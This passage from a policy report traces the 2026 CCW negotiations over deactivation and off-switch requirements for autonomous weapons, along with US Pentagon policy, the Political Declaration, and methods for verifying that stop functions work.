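He openly took this wording from Amended Protocol II's rule for anti-vehicle mines, which sets no numerical limits. The protocol's rule for antipersonnel mines would have been a much stricter model. Under the American version, a government could say that an off-switch was not feasible because an enemy might jam or forge the shutdown command. It could use every other military argument against off-switches in the same way.

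The American wording, which is based on military purpose, would cover a weapon that attacks soldiers after a ceasefire. A rule about malfunctions would not, because the weapon may be working as its designers intended. The weapon's owner would still decide when its military purpose had ended, which weakens this advantage.

The United States also proposed a separate measure, again only where feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack. It did so partly to answer Ireland and others, who worried that a long time might pass between a person's decision and the weapon's attack. The US delegate argued that three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of likely effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. He said that destroying or neutralising a weapon and intervening in its operation are sometimes not feasible.

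China also wanted a weaker clause, under which developers would include deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". Its delegate said that some small autonomous weapons already deactivate when they lose contact. He also objected to limits on duration and area, arguing that different battles call for different measures. These positions are hard to reconcile with China's 2022 paper, which described the ability to suspend a weapon at any time as a characteristic of acceptable weapons.

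Ireland suggested that people must be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. It added that an autonomous weapon might do better than an ordinary one, because its software can call off an attack after a person no longer can.

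These are good objections to a rule requiring constant control, but Norway said the proposal did not require it. In Norway's reading, if the law requires a person to make a judgement at some point, that person must be able to make the weapon follow it at that point. A crew could then fire an interceptor that has no means of recall and flies for ten seconds. A patrol boat that hunts for months would need a means of recall, because its owner would have to reassess the mission many times.

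Pakistan explained most clearly the difference between requiring care and requiring the capacity to stop a weapon. Its delegate said that "care is a standard of conduct", whereas capacity is an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a diligent commander has met it whatever the weapon is capable of, even if the commander cannot stop a drone because it has no receiver.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were duties. Israel regarded them as examples of tools that states may use where appropriate, and Australia would not accept wording that required them in all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said all of them were necessary. It argued that they were already mild, since the text set no maximum area or time and required only that users be *able* to limit a weapon's effects. The chair had removed the limit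 on the number of attacks from his latest suggestions. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria asked him to restore it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion.

### The report that states adopted

The group adopted its final report by consensus at a meeting that officially ended on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version describes what an autonomous weapon is and affirms the need for human control and judgement, but it does not mention design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

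It is unconfirmed whether the clause on deactivation survived, and in what form. The UN's disarmament office lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). Human Rights Watch does not include the clause among the deletions it describes. When the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a revised draft on 3 September, he announced the removal of a different paragraph but not of this one, according to the United Nations transcript. These are weak signs that some version remained, perhaps with the qualifications that the United States or China wanted.

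The clause on mission parameters was almost certainly still in the text at the adoption, because Türkiye had put on record how it understood the clause only hours earlier, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye read it as still allowing a weapon to act by itself within parameters that a person has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. Software that moved a boat away from its owner's radio could fit that description, although Türkiye was not discussing such a case.

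The December draft had said that states "must" take its requirements and measures into account in design, development and use. The loss of the references to design matters more for an off-switch than for most other measures, because a commander can choose a smaller area or a shorter mission on the day of an attack but cannot add a receiver or a timer to a drone already in the air. A rule that applies only to use can still forbid a commander to launch a weapon without an off-switch. But by then the army may have bought 10,000 such weapons, and its commanders will be under pressure to use them.

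The report also does not bind anyone by itself. Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. France, which was satisfied with the draft, reminded the other delegations that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### Two more years

The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 was to decide the next step. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. But CNA points out that the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, but their proposal failed.

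On 21 November the conference instead gave a group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. According to Anews, a Turkish news channel, the group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year.

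Russia had explained its position at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. If a machine identifies targets more accurately than a frightened soldier, a rule that keeps it out of service may lead to more civilian deaths.

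The same argument is less convincing against an off-switch. Requiring a way to stop an accurate weapon does not make it less accurate, though the radio link may make it easier to find or jam. If each state chooses its own form of control, its neighbours also cannot know what to expect. One army might count a radio command as control, and another might count a list of targets that an officer approved the day before.

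Austria, one of the treaty's supporters, wanted binding rules partly to avoid differing national interpretations. It said in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing. The earlier calculation showed that an off-switch can be worth keeping overall even when it isn't worth it to the owner, and a treaty might also persuade the owner to keep it. But a text that Russia and the United States can accept may contain only very weak requirements.

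The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. Under that approach, a weapon like the Harpy, which attacks radars and behaves fairly predictably, would probably not be banned even though nobody can call it back, but would face limits on where and for how long it could operate.

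Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW. The ICRC cites a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument. The General Assembly decides by vote, so one objector could not block the talks. Opponents of antipersonnel mines went outside the CCW in the 1990s and got a complete ban within two years of Amended Protocol II, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. Russia says that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive.

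### American policy and the Political Declaration

The Pentagon has had its own rules since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack.

The directive is more specific about stopping than the diplomats' draft. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. Its controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 edition also applies the Pentagon's AI principles, under which people should be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Tests must include realistic conditions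 and an enemy who adapts, which ought to mean testing the stop command under jamming.

Under the Pentagon's directive, senior officials normally review a new autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which are likely to arise in a war. The directive is department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

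In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. The first version, in February, called on states to design military AI so that people could disengage or deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways. The weaker November version calls for appropriate safeguards against failures and mentions "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" only as an example of how states might respond.

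Both versions apply to unintended behaviour, so neither clearly covers a weapon that still works as designed after the reason for using it has gone. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. It may still help by giving engineers and officers in the endorsing countries something to cite when they ask for a stop function that a manufacturer would rather leave out.

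### Checking a switch that is mostly software

If states agreed on a binding rule with clear numbers, each would want to know whether its rivals were complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether its off-switch works.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check compliance in 2013, for a treaty that would require a person to authorise every attack. Their method relies on a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the contents from the code alone. The procedure would run roughly as follows:

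1. During an attack, the control system records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered, and when.

2. The owner calculates a hash of the record and sends only the hash to an international organisation. The record itself stays secret.

3. If someone later alleges an unlawful attack, the organisation asks for the record and calculates its hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack.

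States could use the same method for stop commands by recording when an operator sent each one and when the weapon stopped attacking. If a drone struck after a ceasefire, an army could then show investigators that the drone had received a genuine stop command but had not stopped. Such proof could help prevent a stray attack from restarting a war.

But the hash proves only that a record has not changed, not that it was true when the owner made it. An owner who wants to cheat can also send no record. Investigators would then have to learn of the attack some other way, such as from wreckage, and match it to a gap in the records. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot send anything to its owner, and if it explodes on its target, any record on board will probably be lost too. The method therefore works best for large weapons that stay in contact and return, and worst for cheap attack drones.

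Records also depend on states agreeing to make weapons traceable, and the final report no longer includes that request. At an earlier session that week, according to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan called traceability and explainability essential for finding out afterwards who was responsible. Russia said it did not understand what these terms meant or how to apply them in practice, and offered to help define them. Russia was right that the terms were vague, but negotiators deleted them instead of defining them.

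Testing is more promising. Observers could ask the owner to stop randomly chosen drones in flight. If 29 drones all stop, the observers can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% would fail under those conditions, which matches the first limit for antipersonnel mines. To be equally confident that no more than one in 1,000 would fail, they would need to see about 3,000 drones stop without a failure. A government might agree to a test with 29 drones, but one with 3,000 would be a very large exercise.

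Random selection also makes it harder to hide a few defective weapons. If 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 have no working stop function, observers who test 30 at random have about a 79% chance of finding at least one. This assumes the owner shows them the whole fleet. The tests would also have to include jamming, and the owner may not want a rival to learn how much jamming the link can withstand. The owner could change the codes after each test, as Frankel suggested for missiles, but observers might still learn the signal's frequency and strength.

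The greatest weakness of both tests and inspections is that an owner can change a weapon's software after the observers leave. Inspectors could calculate a hash of the program on each drone and compare it with the hash of the version they tested. But if the drone's own computer reports the hash, the owner could program it to report the expected answer. Chips that run only approved software would make cheating harder. However, the owner would probably insist on being able to approve urgent updates, and could then approve a wartime version without a stop function.

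Governments also have strong reasons to keep the software secret. An enemy who studied the code might find a way to forge a stop command, and a competitor might copy the rest of the program. Before the September report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that it should not be read as requiring states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. The December draft encouraged states to exchange information about their legal reviews of new weapons, but only voluntarily and with allowance for military and commercial secrets.

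Physical limits are easier to check than limits set in software. An inspector can measure a drone's battery and calculate roughly how long the drone can fly, and an owner cannot double that time with a software update. A timer on a separate circuit, with no connection to the main computer, would be easier to examine than a timer in the program. Soldiers can still fit a larger battery or bypass a circuit, but they would have to alter every drone by hand, which is slower and easier to discover than sending new software to a whole fleet.

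During a war, the side that captures a weapon may be the only one able to examine it, as happened with the V2U, and that side has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. States could let a neutral team examine wrecks and publish its findings. The team could usually tell whether a drone had a receiver, but if the drone had burned, the team might never learn whether the software would have obeyed a stop command.
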